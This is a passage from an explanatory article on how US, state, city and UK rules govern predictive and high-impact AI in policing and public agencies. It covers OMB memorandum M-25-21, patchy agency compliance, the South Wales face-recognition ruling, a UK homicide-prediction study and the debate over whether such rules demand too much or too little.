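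The main federal rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that crime forecasts, weapon detection, suspect identification and bail scores are high-impact when they serve as such a basis.

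Federal agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, though a qualitative comparison is enough. A colleague who did not work on the system must review the assessment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or safely stop using the system.

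The memorandum exempts small, short pilots, allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement, and lets officials decide that a system listed as presumed high-impact is not high-impact. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a federal agency could use a points system like the one in Los Angeles's Operation LASER without following any of these steps.

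Compliance was patchy when FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required entries for 90 deployed high-impact systems and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Energy had reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems, which exempted them. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, whose systems are among the most likely to lead to an arrest, were among the agencies that had published no update.

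Homeland Security published an updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the immigration enforcement agency ICE had relabelled as a pilot its licence-plate tool, which had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted the entries about safeguards. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated people's likelihood of absconding since 2019. The Justice Department had not published an update by August, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). In January the FBI, part of that department, disclosed nine high-impact systems in use and had completed the required steps for none of them. These are failures to document, and some agencies may have done more testing than they published.

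The memorandum does not bind city police, schools or state courts. Joh does not expect the Constitution to supply the missing rules. Police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, and courts define it so flexibly that officers can probably add a forecast to their other reasons for a stop.

Some states and cities have their own rules. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. Seattle requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before departments acquire it, and New York City requires its police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance tool. These rules mostly deal with approval and disclosure. A Washington State law on face recognition goes further and requires agencies to test a system in operational conditions before they use it for decisions with legal effects. It also forbids police to use a match as the only grounds for probable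 cause, the standard for an arrest.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute, so police use of prediction falls under data-protection, equality and human-rights law. The leading case shows that these laws can require police to check their software for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the judges held that this did not excuse the force from its own duty to check.

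In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official data could predict who would commit murder. The ministry originally called the study the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". It said the work was for research only, used data on people with at least one conviction, and would lead to a published report. Statewatch said the data also covered people without convictions, including victims and people who had harmed themselves.

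If nobody acts on the predictions, the project works like a silent trial, and its report could show whether operational use would make sense. The rarity of homicide is a serious obstacle to such use. Suppose 100 of 250,000 people will kill someone within a year, and a model that flags the riskiest 1% finds half of those 100. It would flag 2,500 people, of whom 2,450 (98%) would not kill anyone that year.

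### Who has to measure what

| Rules | Developer | Agency using the system |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Accuracy, foreseeable risks, performance after sale | Effects on the people concerned, and whether oversight works locally |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Nothing directly | Performance before and during use, impact, benefit over the existing process |
| UK law | Nothing specific to prediction | Effects on equality and privacy |

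None of these rules requires anyone to compare injuries with and without the system. An agency may also depend on the developer for the tests it must carry out. Under the American memorandum, an agency that can't see a vendor's model must either query the model and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results. A contract could give the agency better access. But GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the agencies it reviewed were not yet systematically collecting lessons from AI purchases, such as which terms on testing and data rights work well.

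The police also have to tell the developer what officers found when they responded to alerts, since only the police have this information. The EU's monitoring duty does not require the police to share sensitive operational data, so a developer could meet it without learning how many alerts were wrong.

### Too little or too slow

People who think the rules demand too little can point out that neither the EU nor the American rules set a maximum rate of false alarms or injuries, and that both leave much of the judgement to organisations that want to sell or use the system. Public records do not make up for this, because an agency can complete the required form without revealing how often a tool is wrong. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that auditors found the required information in Homeland Security's January inventory,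 but that the inventory contained little about how well immigration tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), however, argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department fell short of even minimal standards.

The rules also rely on human oversight, which costs money. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture says that staff cuts have made such oversight unworkable (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

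An argument against these requirements is that delay can also injure people. Philip Lukens, a former police chief, told the National Academies workshop that agencies should weigh requirements for validation against the urgency of the threat. If a child-protection score really does cut hospital admissions for injuries by a third, as one trial suggested, more children will be hospitalised with injuries each year that paperwork delays its use. Fixed costs also fall hardest on small agencies. David Weisburd, a criminologist who moderated the workshop's closing discussion, noted that some small police departments lack the resources or knowledge even to question a vendor properly.

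So far the federal record contains more evidence of tools running without safeguards than of safeguards stopping useful tools. Homeland Security kept high-impact systems in use for months after the deadline without publishing the required information. The Coast Guard retired a tool for finding people in distress in the water, but FedScoop gives no reason, so it isn't clear that the rules were the cause. The inventories can't show how often safeguards stop useful tools, because they leave out any tool that officials gave up on before proposing it.

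Rules could reduce the delay by basing the evidence they require on the response a system triggers. Only systems whose mistakes can injure someone, such as a detector that summons armed officers, would then need a silent trial first.
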